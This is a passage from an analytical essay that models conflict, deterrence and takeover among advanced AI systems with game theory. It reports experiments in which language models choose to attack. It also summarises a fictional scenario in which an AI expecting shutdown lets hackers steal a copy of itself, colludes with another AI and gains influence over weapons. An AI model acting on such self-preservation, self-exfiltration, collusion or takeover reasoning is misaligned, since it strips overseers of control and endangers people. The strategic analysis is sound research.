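The thresholds also depend on what hidden agents can do. If they never help anyone, the threshold for striking rises from 0.039 to 0.474 over two hundred later steps. The threshold for collaborating with a partner that responds in kind rises from 0.459 to 0.85 over sixty later steps, so the case for collaboration becomes much more robust than the case for attack. Long delays also raise the threshold for striking. Over six later steps, it rises from 0.398 to 0.768 if no hidden agent's reply can arrive before the fifth step. Distance causes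 such delays between stars, but AI systems on the same network could reply almost at once.

Dam constructs a case in which striking protects an agent from a third party that it does not threaten. The strike reveals the agent to a weak attacker, which attacks first. A strong attacker then has less reason to expect the agent to be there, and uses its only attack elsewhere. In the example, the agent can expect to be there at the start of 4.87 of the seven steps if it strikes, but only 1.97 if it does nothing.

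In this simplified model, an attack either destroys its target completely or leaves it untouched, and attacking carries no penalty of its own. The deciding agent cares only about survival, so it gains nothing by taking over a rival's resources. Dam's thresholds therefore apply to attacks made out of fear, and would have to change for a system that also wanted those resources.

### What language models do in such games

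Researchers can put present language models in games with the same structure, although these models are not the systems in question. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had copies of a model play one another. The models were GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini from OpenAI, Sonnet from Anthropic and Gemini from Google. In each period, every agent chose to attack or do nothing. The prompt ranked the outcomes in the same order as the payoff table but gave no numbers. The first attack ended the game, so a victim could never retaliate.

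Chupilkin ran the game in four versions. In the baseline, two agents played without knowing how many periods there would be. The other versions added a third agent, told the agents there would be exactly 10 periods, or let them send each other non-binding public messages. All games stopped after 10 periods if nobody had attacked. Each model played each version 20 times, for a total of 320 games. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in an attack. The rates for single models are calculated from the averages and differences Chupilkin reports, and the bottom row from the number of attackers in each game.

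| | Baseline | Three agents | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All models | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |
| Share of agents that attacked | 49.4% | 62.1% | 82.5% | 25.6% |

Some of the increase with three agents comes from having one more player who might attack. But the extra player also made individual agents more aggressive, as Schelling's watchmen example would lead us to expect. The share of agents that attacked rose from 79 of 160 (49%) to 149 of 240 (62%).

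The reasons the models wrote before choosing also resemble the theory. GPT-5 wrote in one game that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff", which is the logic of pre-emption. Sonnet wrote that many peaceful periods were worth more than a single gain. Chupilkin sorted these texts by type and found that about half of those in the baseline favoured cooperation when the number of periods is unknown, while 28% were precautionary or pre-emptive. The count is weighted towards peaceful games because a game without an attack produced ten periods of text, while most of the others produced only one. Chupilkin also warns against assuming that such texts show how a model really decides.

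In the baseline, 51 of the 52 attacks came in the first period, before the agents had any experience of each other. Almost no game had time for trust to grow and then break down, which limits what the experiment can show. The baseline is close to a one-shot game in which the players know that play might continue.

The wording of the prompt therefore matters a lot, and it leaves out whether payoffs add up over the periods. If they do, an attack ends the income from peace, so with the payoffs from the table, a player that expects the other to stay peaceful should hold back if its δ is at least 0.4. If only the final outcome counts, attacking is better whatever the other player does. GPT-5 and Sonnet may therefore have differed less in their willingness to attack than in how they read the rules.

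The effect of messages is similarly uncertain. Chupilkin reports that agents could read one another's messages only from the second period on, yet first-period attacks fell from 51 to 33, so most of the improvement came before any agent had read a message. The mere prospect of communication, or its mention in the prompt, seems to have made the agents less aggressive. Games in which both agents attacked fell from 27 to 7, but games in which one attacked a peaceful opponent rose from 25 to 27.

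With 20 games per cell, a single game moves a model's attack rate by 5 percentage points. GPT-5's apparent responses to the third agent and to messages each amount to one game. Sonnet never attacked in the baseline, but that is compatible with a true attack rate as high as about 14%. The pooled effects are more certain. The third agent raised the attack rate by 16.3 points (standard error 4.7), and messages lowered it by 22.5 points (standard error 5.8). These standard errors measure only chance variation for four particular models and one wording, not how results would differ with other models or prompts.

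The most striking result, the attack in every game with a known end, is exactly what backward induction predicts, but it does not hold for language models in general. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in prisoner's dilemmas and related games, including one with exactly the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and an announced length of 10 rounds. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, which still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth, as a player would if it cooperated only for fear of punishment.

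One likely cause of the difference is that exploitation did not end the game in Affonso's experiment, so players could punish it. Affonso also labelled the options with neutral letters, whereas Chupilkin's agents had to choose between "attack" and "do nothing". The evidence on the most advanced models is limited because each played only once against each fixed strategy. The paper also reports 51,906 trials in total but 54,560 for one of its two parts, so its exact figures call for some caution.

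Cooperation also changed sharply between generations of models. In Affonso's data it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. Jervis wrote that one reason states cannot relax is that a peaceful state's intentions or leaders might change. An AI system's rivals would face the same risk, because its next update could make it less cooperative.

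*GT-HarmBench*, the test set with the defence minister's dilemma, puts the choice into realistic stories. Its 1,535 scenarios draw on a public catalogue of AI risks, and 15 models each played every scenario once against themselves. They reached the jointly best outcome in 61% of cases overall and in 47% of the prisoner's dilemmas, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 98% and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 2%. The rate was 77% in Chicken, where mutual exploitation is the worst outcome for both players, so each wants to exploit only if the other gives way. It was only 57% in the Stag Hunt, even though neither player gains there by exploiting a restrained partner.

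GPT-5.1 both wrote and checked the scenarios, and the models had nothing real at stake. Having each model play against itself also inflated the scores, which were 6 points lower on average when different models played each other. Most of that loss fell on the most cooperative models.

Non-binding messages did not always help in *GT-HarmBench*. In Chicken, they raised the share of games in which both players chose to exploit from 6% to 26%, because models often did so when they expected the other side to give way. Contracts raised the share to 38%. Of the five measures *GT-HarmBench* tested, a trusted mediator that privately recommended an action to each player was the most effective, improving the overall score by 31 percentage points.

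The models' choices depended as much on how the game was presented as on the game itself. When the stories included explicit payoffs, the rate of jointly best outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken fell by 10.6 points. When the team removed the stories and left only the payoffs, models chose to exploit in about 91% of the prisoner's dilemmas. Chupilkin's bare prompt is close to this abstract form, which may partly explain why three of his four models attacked so readily. A system that calculated its own gains and losses would also reduce the choice to its payoffs.

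## Whether mutual exploitation lasts or ends with one winner

Mutual exploitation might go on indefinitely, or one system might eventually beat all the others. Lawless competition can be orderly, though Gleave's word "chaos" suggests a lack of structure. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) defines anarchy as a system in which participants can seize and defend resources without regulation from above, and argues that it is a fragile "spontaneous order".

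### Producing and fighting

In Hirshleifer's theory, every contestant divides its effort between using the resources it has and fighting to gain or keep resources. The fighting need not be violent. Hirshleifer's *The Dark Side of the Force* counts lawsuits and sabotage between competing firms as contests, so exploitation among AI systems fits the theory well enough.

Anarchy lasts only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns and each contestant earns more than the minimum it needs to survive. Otherwise it breaks down into either something more organised, such as a hierarchy, or a formless state that Hirshleifer calls "amorphy".

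A small model with these ingredients shows where the first condition comes from. Suppose rivals fight over a fixed stock of resources and get shares proportional to their fighting effort raised to the power m. The decisiveness parameter, m, measures how strongly extra effort turns into gains. A rival that fights four times as hard as another gets twice as much if m is 0.5, four times as much if m is 1, and sixteen times as much if m is 2.

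Suppose also that a rival can fight only with what it holds. If it holds a share p of the stock and spends a fraction f of that share on fighting, its fighting effort is f × p. For two rivals this gives

p₁/p₂ = (f₁p₁ / f₂p₂)^m

and, with the shares collected on one side,

p₁/p₂ = (f₁/f₂)^(m/(1−m))

The new exponent is larger than m because winning pays for more fighting. Each rival has (1 − f) × p left for production and chooses f to make this as large as possible. Raising f slightly wins a larger share but leaves less of it for production, and at the best f the two effects cancel out. For N equal rivals, that happens when

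f = m(N − 1)/(N − m)

The table shows the fraction of all resources that goes into fighting.

| Decisiveness m | Two rivals | Ten rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 47% |
| 0.8 | 67% | 78% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 94% |

No rival can do better by fighting less on its own, so this waste can continue as long as the rivals survive. As the number of rivals grows, f approaches m. The payoffs in the first section (3 each for mutual restraint and 1 each for mutual exploitation) correspond to two rivals with an m of 0.8, who lose two thirds of their income to fighting.

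The survival condition limits how many rivals there can be. Suppose the stock is worth 100 and each rival needs an income of at least 5. In peace, the stock could support twenty rivals. With an m of 0.5 it can support only ten, and with an m of 0.8 only four. If there are more, some will fail until the stock can support the rest. Mutual exploitation could therefore end with a few survivors that go on fighting rather than a single winner.

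Poverty may matter less among AI systems than among people, though, because a program can survive as a stored copy that needs almost no income and return when conditions improve. Copying also makes it easy for new rivals to appear.

### Why anarchy breaks down when m reaches 1

Suppose two rivals always spend the same fraction of their resources on fighting, but one starts with twice as much as the other. With an m of 0.5, the stronger rival's advantage shrinks from 2 to 1.4 after one round of fighting, then 1.2, then 1.1. With an m of 1.5, it grows from 2 to 2.8, then 4.8, then 10.4, and the weaker rival soon has nothing.

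When m is exactly 1, the advantage stays at 2 as long as both spend the same fraction of their resources on fighting. But if one spends a fraction 10% larger than the other's, its relative position improves by 10% every round. From an equal start, it would hold more than ten times as much as its rival after 25 rounds. Each therefore has to outspend the other, and the formula gives an f of 100%, which leaves nothing for production.

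The threshold is exactly 1 only because these rivals have no income except from the resources they are fighting over. A rival with outside income could lose a round and recover. An AI system with a wealthy owner might have such income, and anarchy between two of these systems could last at a somewhat higher m.

Nobody has measured m for conflict between AI systems, but some features would raise it. If a rival runs a million copies of one program, an exploit that works on one copy may work on all of them, so a little extra effort in finding it could decide the conflict. The value of m would also be high if attacks usually disarmed their victims, or if an attacker could immediately use captured computers for its next attack.

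Other features would make a single winner less likely. Using an exploit can reveal it to the victim, who may then block it, as KataGo's developers did within months. If resources were spread across many places, each with its own defences, an attacker would have to start again at each one. An exploit would also work against fewer systems if they differed from one another. The Go adversary, for example, rarely beat programs it had not trained against.

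m is a different quantity from the cost of an attack. Thefts that always succeed but never take more than 1% of a victim's money are cheap and reliable, yet fighting with them would not be very decisive.

A contest that could end with one winner may stop before it does. Agastya and McAfee (2006) modelled a war that a side can win only by winning a series of battles. They found two kinds of steady equilibrium, one in which the sides fight until one wins and one in which they stop fighting. As a side gets closer to losing the war, its chance of winning the next battle falls, which may give the weaker side a reason to stop.

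### A head start

Hirshleifer's contestants are all present from the start. With advanced AI, one system may be ready before any of its rivals. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein examine this case in a draft called *The Polarity Problem*, which asks whether the future will contain one extremely powerful AI system or several. They define an attack as any action that permanently disempowers a rival that has not yet put up a defence. The result depends on the following times:

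- **Attack time (AT)** is how long a system needs to plan and carry out an attack.
- **Defence time (DT)** is how long a system needs to plan and put up a defence.
- **Lag time (LT)** is how far the second system's development is behind the first's.
- **Takeoff time (TT)** is how long a system needs, after it comes into existence, before it can begin on either an attack or a defence.

The first system can attack at TT + AT. The second starts later by LT, so its defence is ready at LT + TT + DT. Since TT is on both sides, it makes no difference, and only one system survives if

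AT < LT + DT

Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 3. If the second system is 15 days behind the first, its defence is ready 12 days before the attack, and both systems survive. If it is 28 days behind, the attack comes one day before its defence is ready.

The second system is certain to lose if either its lag or its defence time alone is longer than the attack time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example in which someone expects the lag to last months while attacks and defences take days. This person assigns 92% probability to cases where the second system is certain to lose, so their probability of a single survivor is at least 92%.

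In another example, the average times are 30 for attack, 3 for defence and 15 for the lag, with some random variation in each. The probability of a single survivor is about 0.3%. Raising the average lag to 27, with the same variation, would increase that probability to 50%, so a few weeks of delay could decide whether one system survives or many do.

The two philosophers tentatively argue that both the lag and the defence time will probably be longer than the attack time. They note that lags should be short if many projects are working on advanced AI, and long if progress comes in unpredictable jumps.

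However, in the model, no attack can disempower a system that has completed its defence. If nobody ever solves adversarial robustness, a system might never complete such a defence. DT would then be infinite, and the first attacker would win whatever the lag. The model's attack is equally extreme, because it permanently disables every undefended rival. In the terms used earlier, π is 1 before the defence is ready and 0 afterwards. For permanently exploitable systems, it makes more sense to treat DT as the time needed to set up backups and weapons that would survive an attack. A late starter would then need enough time to become hard to disable permanently, even if it could never become safe from attack.

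### Whether they have to fight until only one remains

According to one line of thought, AI systems with different goals will inevitably fight until only one remains. If every system wants to use the entire world for its own purpose, and no two purposes are compatible, each system is a permanent threat to all the others. Even a new version of the same system is a threat if its developers have changed its goals. Agreements cannot last, because everyone knows that everyone else intends to win in the end.

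In this situation, a system that waits may face more rivals. Suppose its chance of carrying out a successful attack doubles every year, while the number of rivals it would have to share or contest the spoils with grows by half. The system should wait until its chance is close to 100%. If instead its chance grows by half each year and the number of rivals doubles, its prospects only get worse, and it should attack now, even if it is very likely to fail. The result could be a stream of doomed attacks by systems that had no hope of keeping up.

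By this argument, systems have a reason to fight, but one of them can win only if fighting is also decisive. In the model based on Hirshleifer's theory, every rival fights all the time, yet nobody wins as long as m, which measures how decisive fighting is, stays below 1.

The argument also assumes that a share of the world is worth little compared with all of it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein extend their model to systems that weigh the chances and values of different results. Let W be the value of attacking and winning, L the value of attacking and failing, and S the value of not attacking. A system should attack if its chance of victory is greater than

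(S − L)/(W − L)

If a system values a successful attack at 100, staying peaceful at 50 and a failed attack at 40, a 17% chance of success is enough to make attacking worthwhile. If failure brings ruin, valued at 0, the system needs a chance above 50%. If it is also nearly satisfied with what it has, and so values staying peaceful at 90, it needs a chance above 90%. If a failed attack leaves it no worse off than staying peaceful, any chance is enough. This is why the two philosophers recommend making failed attacks worse for the attacker and building systems whose goals can be satisfied with limited resources. They expect the first system to attack unless failure would leave it substantially worse off.

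The opposite view is that many systems would hold one another in check, because a system could rule alone only by defeating all its rivals. If it had an independent 90% chance of defeating each of nine rivals, it would have only a 39% chance of defeating all nine. It would also have to divide its resources among nine attacks. But if one exploit worked on every rival, the chances would not be independent, and nine rivals might offer little more protection than one.

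Rivals can also combine against the strongest. Suppose the leader has 40 units of fighting effort and three others have 20 each. If m is 2, the leader would be favoured 4 to 1 over any one of them, but the three acting together would be favoured 2.25 to 1 over the leader. High decisiveness, which hurts weak rivals that fight alone, would then help them. But each of the three would prefer to leave the fighting to the other two. Sharing information and computers also gives allies more opportunities to exploit one another, and they must consider which of them will be strongest once the leader is gone.

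Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that systems should be less willing to attack if they don't know whether they are ahead. A system that may be behind is less likely to succeed and more likely to be attacked, so it has more reason to spend its time on defence. This differs from the finding that fear can make peaceful parties strike first, because the systems Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe can choose a defence that works. If a system can only strike or wait, uncertainty about its position could make it more aggressive.

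Several systems may therefore survive if the race is close, attacks take long to prepare, and an attacker must develop a separate attack for each rival. The surviving systems would still fight one another. Having more rivals makes it less likely that one system wins, but raises the share of resources that goes into fighting, from 33% with two rivals to 47% with ten if m is 0.5.

### When conflict only moves wealth around

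*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* raises the possibility that conflict between AI systems would mostly transfer wealth, in which case constant conflict might cost less than expected.

For this to happen, what the attacker takes has to keep its value. Money does, and so does a data centre captured in working order, but bombed factories and corrupted databases are no use to anyone. If the attacker copies the victim's research, the victim still has it too.

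The victim also has to be unable or unwilling to destroy what it is losing. A system that expected to lose its computers might wipe them first, or threaten to, to deter the attacker. A system fighting for survival might attack power stations or supply lines that neither side wanted. Since AI systems would share these with people, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein worry that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of long wars between AI systems.

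Even a perfect transfer uses up resources, because both sides spend them on bringing it about or preventing it. In the model above, which includes no destruction, two rivals with an m of 0.5 still lose a third of what they could have produced. If conflict also destroyed half of the rest, they would be left with a third. Conflict that destroys nothing may also be more frequent, because there is more to win.

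Total wealth is the wrong measure of how people fare. If a system that serves them well loses everything to a hostile one, the total stays the same, but people may lose everything.

Who holds the resources also affects whether many systems are better for people than one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose each new AI system has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If only one system survives, people have a 10% chance of a good result, but in a large population about 10% of the systems will be on humanity's side, and these might protect people or win allies. They therefore tentatively prefer many systems, unless conflict is persistent. That exception makes their view compatible with that of Gleave, who tentatively prefers one dominant system to constant conflict, despite the risks of concentrated power.

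### Conquest and merger

A single power could arise by conquest, but this would not permanently end the problem if AI systems can never become robust. The winner would still have weaknesses, and would be secure only while everyone else was too far behind to find and use them. It would have to stop anyone from building a system close to its level. It would also have to keep its copies and successors from developing different goals, since they would know its weaknesses better than anyone.

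A single system could also come about by agreement. Gleave suggests that developers who saw the conflict coming might join forces and build one AI system that tried to balance all their wishes. The gains could be large. For example, if two equal rivals with an m of 0.5 and a stock worth 100 fight, each has an income of 33. If they merge and no longer need to fight, they have 100 to divide, so any division that gives each more than 33 leaves both better off. With ten rivals, fighting leaves each with about 5, while an equal division gives each 10.

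The closer m is to 1, the more a merger saves. But when m is above 1, the stronger rival can expect to win everything by fighting, so it has less reason to share. A merger is most likely while the rivals are still close in strength or do not know which of them is ahead.

Gleave cites as a precedent the Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed in 1946. The plan would have given the United Nations a permanent monopoly over nuclear technology and the power to impose sanctions even on permanent members of the Security Council. It shows that a government has seriously proposed giving up a decisive technology to a common authority, but it never came into force, so it is not an example of rivals doing so. The countries would also have remained separate states with their own armies, whereas AI developers who merged their systems completely might have no independent power to fall back on.

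### A fictional merger

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a work of fiction that combines several of these ideas. It is set mostly in 2027, when three American companies are about a month apart in the race to build advanced AI. One company's system, Agent-4, has developed goals of its own and expects its makers to shut it down. It lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself to reach Deep-1, the leading Chinese system, which also has its own goals.

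The two systems agree to cooperate and form something like a merged company, made up of hundreds of thousands of copies of both. They mix these copies throughout the Chinese developer's operations so that neither side can easily betray the other. Two of the American companies merge as well and choose Elara-3 as their joint model.

By December, Agent-4 and its ally, now called Deep-2, have gained influence over the weapons of several countries. They put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, and know that Elara-3 will soon be far ahead of them. They offer to let it keep the Earth if they get most of the rest of the universe. Elara-3 would probably win a war, but it dislikes the destruction and does not want to risk losing everything. It accepts 25% of space, with 25% going to Agent-4 and 50% to Deep-2.

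To enforce the deal, the three systems design a fourth, Consensus-1, which will run on most of the world's AI chips. Making suitable chips takes almost a year. Meanwhile, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing capacity, and the deal could collapse at any time. Even after Consensus-1 is running, the three systems are not entirely sure it has the goals they meant to give it.

By the earlier formula, the two weaker systems are choosing between a 10% chance of everything and a guaranteed share much larger than 10%, so their choice makes sense. Elara-3's choice depends on its values, since a system in the same position that did not mind casualties or risk might have fought. The weaker systems get such good terms partly because they can threaten harm that matters more to Elara-3 than to them.

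The story cannot show that such a settlement is likely, because its author chose both the characters' values and the ending. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says the events seem a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic, but he takes them seriously because similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. He names two other possible endings, in which the United States keeps racing and wins everything, or a third world war breaks out.

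## Deterrence: restraint kept by the threat of retaliation

Rivals that can neither conquer one another nor agree to merge may still leave one another alone out of fear of retaliation. In the repeated game, the victim could punish the attacker only by exploiting it in return. This punishment was too weak to restrain even a very patient party once the disarming probability, π, reached 0.5. A heavier punishment can deter attacks at a higher π.

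### What retaliation does to the payoff table

Let D be the damage that retaliation does to an attacker, in the same units as the payoffs. A party that exploits a restrained one still gets 5, but with probability 1 − π the victim can hit back. The attacker's average payoff is then

5 − (1 − π)D

Restraint yields 3, so a lone attack does not pay if

(1 − π)D ≥ 2

This holds for any π up to 0.8 if D is 10, and up to 0.98 if D is 100. A threat that will probably fail can therefore still deter if it is severe enough. The size of D stops mattering only when π is 1.

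If D is 10 and π is 0.5, a lone attacker loses 5 on average to retaliation, which cancels its entire gain. Two parties that attack at the same time still get 1 each, assuming this payoff already includes the harm they do to each other.

| | Other party restrains | Other party exploits |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Exploit** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Against a restrained party, restraint now yields 3 and exploiting yields 0. Against an exploiting party, restraint yields 0 and exploiting yields 1. Mutual restraint and mutual exploitation are both equilibria, as in the Stag Hunt, so each party's best move depends on what it expects from the other.

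Let q be the probability, in one party's estimate, that the other will attack. Restraint is worth 3(1 − q), because it earns 3 if the other party stays peaceful and nothing if it attacks. Attacking earns nothing against a peaceful party and 1 against an attacker, so it is worth q. Attacking is better if

q > 3(1 − q)

which means that q has to be above 3/4. The same steps for any π and D give a threshold of ((1 − π)D − 2)/((1 − π)D − 1). With a D of 10, the thresholds are:

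| Disarming probability π | Suspicion above which a party attacks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 89% |
| 0.2 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.7 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 0% |

Peace is robust over the first half of this range but very fragile near the end. If a newly discovered class of exploit raises π from 0.5 to 0.75, two parties that each put the chance of an attack at 40% will go from restraint to war, even though neither has become more hostile.

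Deterrence is also better at keeping peace than at creating it, because retaliation penalizes only a party that attacks a peaceful one. If two parties already exploit each other, each gets 1, and the first to stop drops to 0, just as in the original game. By contrast, if the effort of attacking lowers the attacker's payoff by more than 2, restraint is better whatever the other party does, as shown earlier.

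The size of the prize matters as well. In the calculation above, an attacker gets 5 whether or not it disarms its victim, but permanent control of a rival might be worth much more. *The Jackpot Jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong* makes the point that the prospect of such a jackpot could destabilise an otherwise stable balance. If a disarming attack is worth J, deterrence requires

πJ + (1 − π)(5 − D) ≤ 3

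When D is 10, J can be at most 11 if π is 0.5, and at most 75 if π is 0.1. A system that expected to gain the whole world's resources from one successful attack would be hard to deter unless π were close to zero.

### A second strike that survives

The threat works only if the victim is able and willing to retaliate after an attack, and the attacker knows this. Nuclear powers put most of their effort into being able to retaliate. They keep weapons for a second strike, meaning retaliation after an attack, on submarines, mobile launchers and aircraft, so that no single attack can destroy all of them.

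An AI system could copy this by storing weapons and backups in separate places. Suppose an attack has an 80% chance of disabling any one store. With a D of 10, a single store leaves the system at the edge of the table above, where the slightest suspicion leads to war. With five stores that fail independently, the chance of losing all of them is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and the threshold for war rises to about 83%. But if all five run the same program, one exploit may disable them all, in which case π stays at 80%. Submarines are much less prone to this kind of shared weakness. An AI system would therefore protect its second strike better by running different programs in its stores than by adding more stores.

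Exploits create a further difficulty, with no close parallel in missiles, because they can compromise the system that is meant to retaliate. After a missile strike, the crew of a submarine whose country has been destroyed presumably still wants to retaliate. An exploit can leave every weapon intact but change what the system controlling them wants, or what it believes about who attacked.

One remedy is to give control of retaliation to people, or to a simple mechanism with formally verified code, rather than leaving it to the AI system's judgement. Such a mechanism is hard to manipulate with arguments, but it may be easier to trigger by mistake.

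An attacker might also start long before the victim suspects anything. According to *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, an attacker who gets into a network while a rival's system is still in development can look for flaws in the system or plant one. A system compromised this way may be unable to retaliate after an attack and have no sign of the problem.

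In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon thinks this kind of doubt could be a mild force for peace if both sides have it. A military that may have intruders in its networks cannot tell whether a failure is its own fault or an enemy's work, so it has less confidence in any complicated operation, and starting a war becomes riskier. But if one side can find all the intruders in its own systems while disabling the other's communications, it gains a large advantage, at least for a time.

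An attacker will lower its estimate of π if it doubts its own tools, and its estimate of D if it doubts the victim's tools. Whether this uncertainty protects the victim depends on which doubt is stronger.

### A threat the victim would carry out

Retaliation does not undo an attack, and it may leave the victim worse off by using up resources or inviting another attack. Suppose the attack leaves the victim with a payoff of 0, and retaliating would lower that to −1. A victim that cares only about its payoff from that point on will not retaliate, and an attacker that foresees this has no reason to hold back.

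The threat need not be certain, however. Let s be the probability that a victim which can retaliate does so. A lone attack then does not pay if

(1 − π) × s × D ≥ 2

If π is 0.5 and D is 10, s must be at least 0.4. A victim may reach that level because other rivals are watching and letting one attack pass would encourage the next, because it has nothing left to lose, or because it arranged beforehand for retaliation to be automatic.

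A victim has much less reason to retaliate when the attack is small. If it would lose 1 unit by retaliating and loses only 0.2 from each theft, retaliation is worthwhile only if it prevents more than five further thefts. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* compares deterrence among exploitable systems to information security today, where states that fear a response might mostly limit themselves to espionage or to narrow attacks such as Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. Mutual deterrence could therefore leave room for a great deal of exploitation. Many thefts, each too small to retaliate against, may add up to a loss the victim would have fought to prevent.

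States have some experience of deterring large cyberattacks. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons (Wildeford and Delaney, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*). Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a threat can deter without a precise red line, meaning a publicly known threshold for retaliation. They cite as evidence that no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid, even though nobody outside the government knows exactly what would trigger retaliation.

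The absence of attacks on the grid is weak evidence of deterrence, because perhaps no one both wanted to attack it and was able to. Also, the victim in this example could retaliate with very different weapons from those used against it, which an independent AI system with no army might be unable to do.

### Weapons that lose value when shown

Deterrence depends on what the attacker believes, so an ability to retaliate is useless as a deterrent while it stays secret. A state can test a missile in full view of its rivals without helping them much to stop the next one. But a system that demonstrates an exploit gives its target a chance to fix the flaw, as KataGo's developers did with one adversary.

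Developers usually close a hole in ordinary software by issuing a patch. CSET points out that they cannot simply patch machine learning systems, and that systems adapted to resist one kind of deception have turned out to be vulnerable to another. The same happened with KataGo. An AI system trying to deter a rival could therefore reveal one exploit and rely on being able to find others. Its deterrent would be its skill at finding exploits, which it could demonstrate on an old version of the target or on a different system. But past discoveries are weaker evidence than a missile test, because even an excellent record doesn't show that the next exploit will be ready when it is needed.

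A hidden exploit can also stop working even if no one reveals it. Suppose a rival's ordinary updates have a 30% chance each year of accidentally removing any given weakness. After three years, a single exploit has a 34% chance of still working. An owner with five independent exploits has about an 88% chance that at least one still works. The owner may not know which ones have failed, because testing them on the rival could reveal them.

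This decay gives the owner a reason to strike early. If it learns that its rival is about to retrain its systems from scratch, it may expect to lose its whole second strike on a known date. A rival that understands this may hide its planned improvements, even if it only wants to be safer.

An owner could instead plant its means of retaliation inside the rival's systems and leave them unused. These implants would survive an attack on the owner, and the owner would not have to break in during a war. But they would work equally well for a surprise attack, and a system that found one in its own code could not tell which purpose it was for.

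Secrecy leaves each side guessing about the other's strength. A system may start a war because it underrates its rival's ability to retaliate after an attack, or it may be deterred by weapons that do not exist. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for deterrence than its actual capabilities. Tests and visible launchers help keep beliefs about nuclear arsenals accurate, but there are few comparable ways to judge a rival's exploits.

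### A race in which fear does not restrain anyone

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the risk of disaster, however large, is not enough to make two parties restrain themselves in a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental tasks. In nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a large enough possible disaster does seem to restrain both sides.

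In Tan's model, two players compete to deploy AGI first. Let p be the probability that the AGI is safe, V the value of having it, K the cost of deploying it, and C the loss that each player suffers if it is unsafe. In the strictest version, the winner takes the whole prize. The payoffs are

First player: pV − (1 − p)C − K

Second player: −(1 − p)C

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines because unsafe AGI ruins both players. The term therefore cancels out when a player compares going first with going second. Going first is better whenever pV is greater than K, however large C is.

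Suppose that p is 0.5, V is 100, K is 10 and C is 200. The first player can expect −60 and the second −100, so both race to go first even though the winner expects a loss. If C is ten times as large, the payoffs are −960 and −1,000, and going first is still better by 40. Tan calls the range of V in which players deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region". With the original C, it runs from 20 to 220. With the larger C, it extends to 2,020. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range in which racing is rational for each player but irrational for the two together.

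Tan contrasts the AGI race with a nuclear standoff, in which a player that waits keeps the status quo and a player that attacks risks retaliation. There, the damage lowers only the attacker's payoff, so greater damage makes a first strike less attractive. In the AGI race, the loser cannot retaliate, because Tan assumes that aligned AGI gives the winner complete dominance in every field. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* makes the same case in plain language and calls mutually assured destruction "merely a baseline condition" of such a race.

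The result depends heavily on what happens if a player waits. Tan compares going first with going second, which assumes that the rival is certain to deploy. Suppose instead that both get 0 if both wait, and that a player that deploys always goes first. Let q be the probability that the rival will deploy if a player waits. With the original numbers, waiting is worth −100q and deploying is worth −60, so waiting is better if q is below 0.6. With the larger C, the threshold rises to 0.96, so fear of the catastrophe restrains the players unless they are nearly certain that the other will deploy.

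Tan would reply that the race has already begun, and that rivals in such a race accelerate by default. This may not be true before a race starts. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from unsafe AI exceeds the advantage of being first. The disagreement is about which of two equilibria the players are heading for, and the payoffs alone don't determine that.

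Tan's cancellation is less of a problem for AI systems that already exist and can exploit one another, because retaliation falls on the attacker and D therefore does not appear on both sides of the comparison. Tan's point still applies to a winner that nobody can retaliate against, since making the threat more severe adds no deterrence.

### Whether advanced AI could disarm a nuclear power

Fearon doubts that even a very advanced AI would give its owner this kind of immunity. He credits Schelling with explaining that nuclear weapons changed international politics mainly because a state can use them against an enemy's population without first defeating its army, though their destructive power also matters. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy by comparison, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. It would remain so even if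 AI made a rival vastly richer.

An AI could end mutual nuclear vulnerability only by making possible either a reliable disarming strike or an almost perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores at nearly the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to succeed in an operation that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. If each of 1,000 independent steps had a 99.9% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeeded would be only 37%. With a 99.99% chance for each step, it would be 90%, which still leaves one chance in ten of nuclear retaliation.

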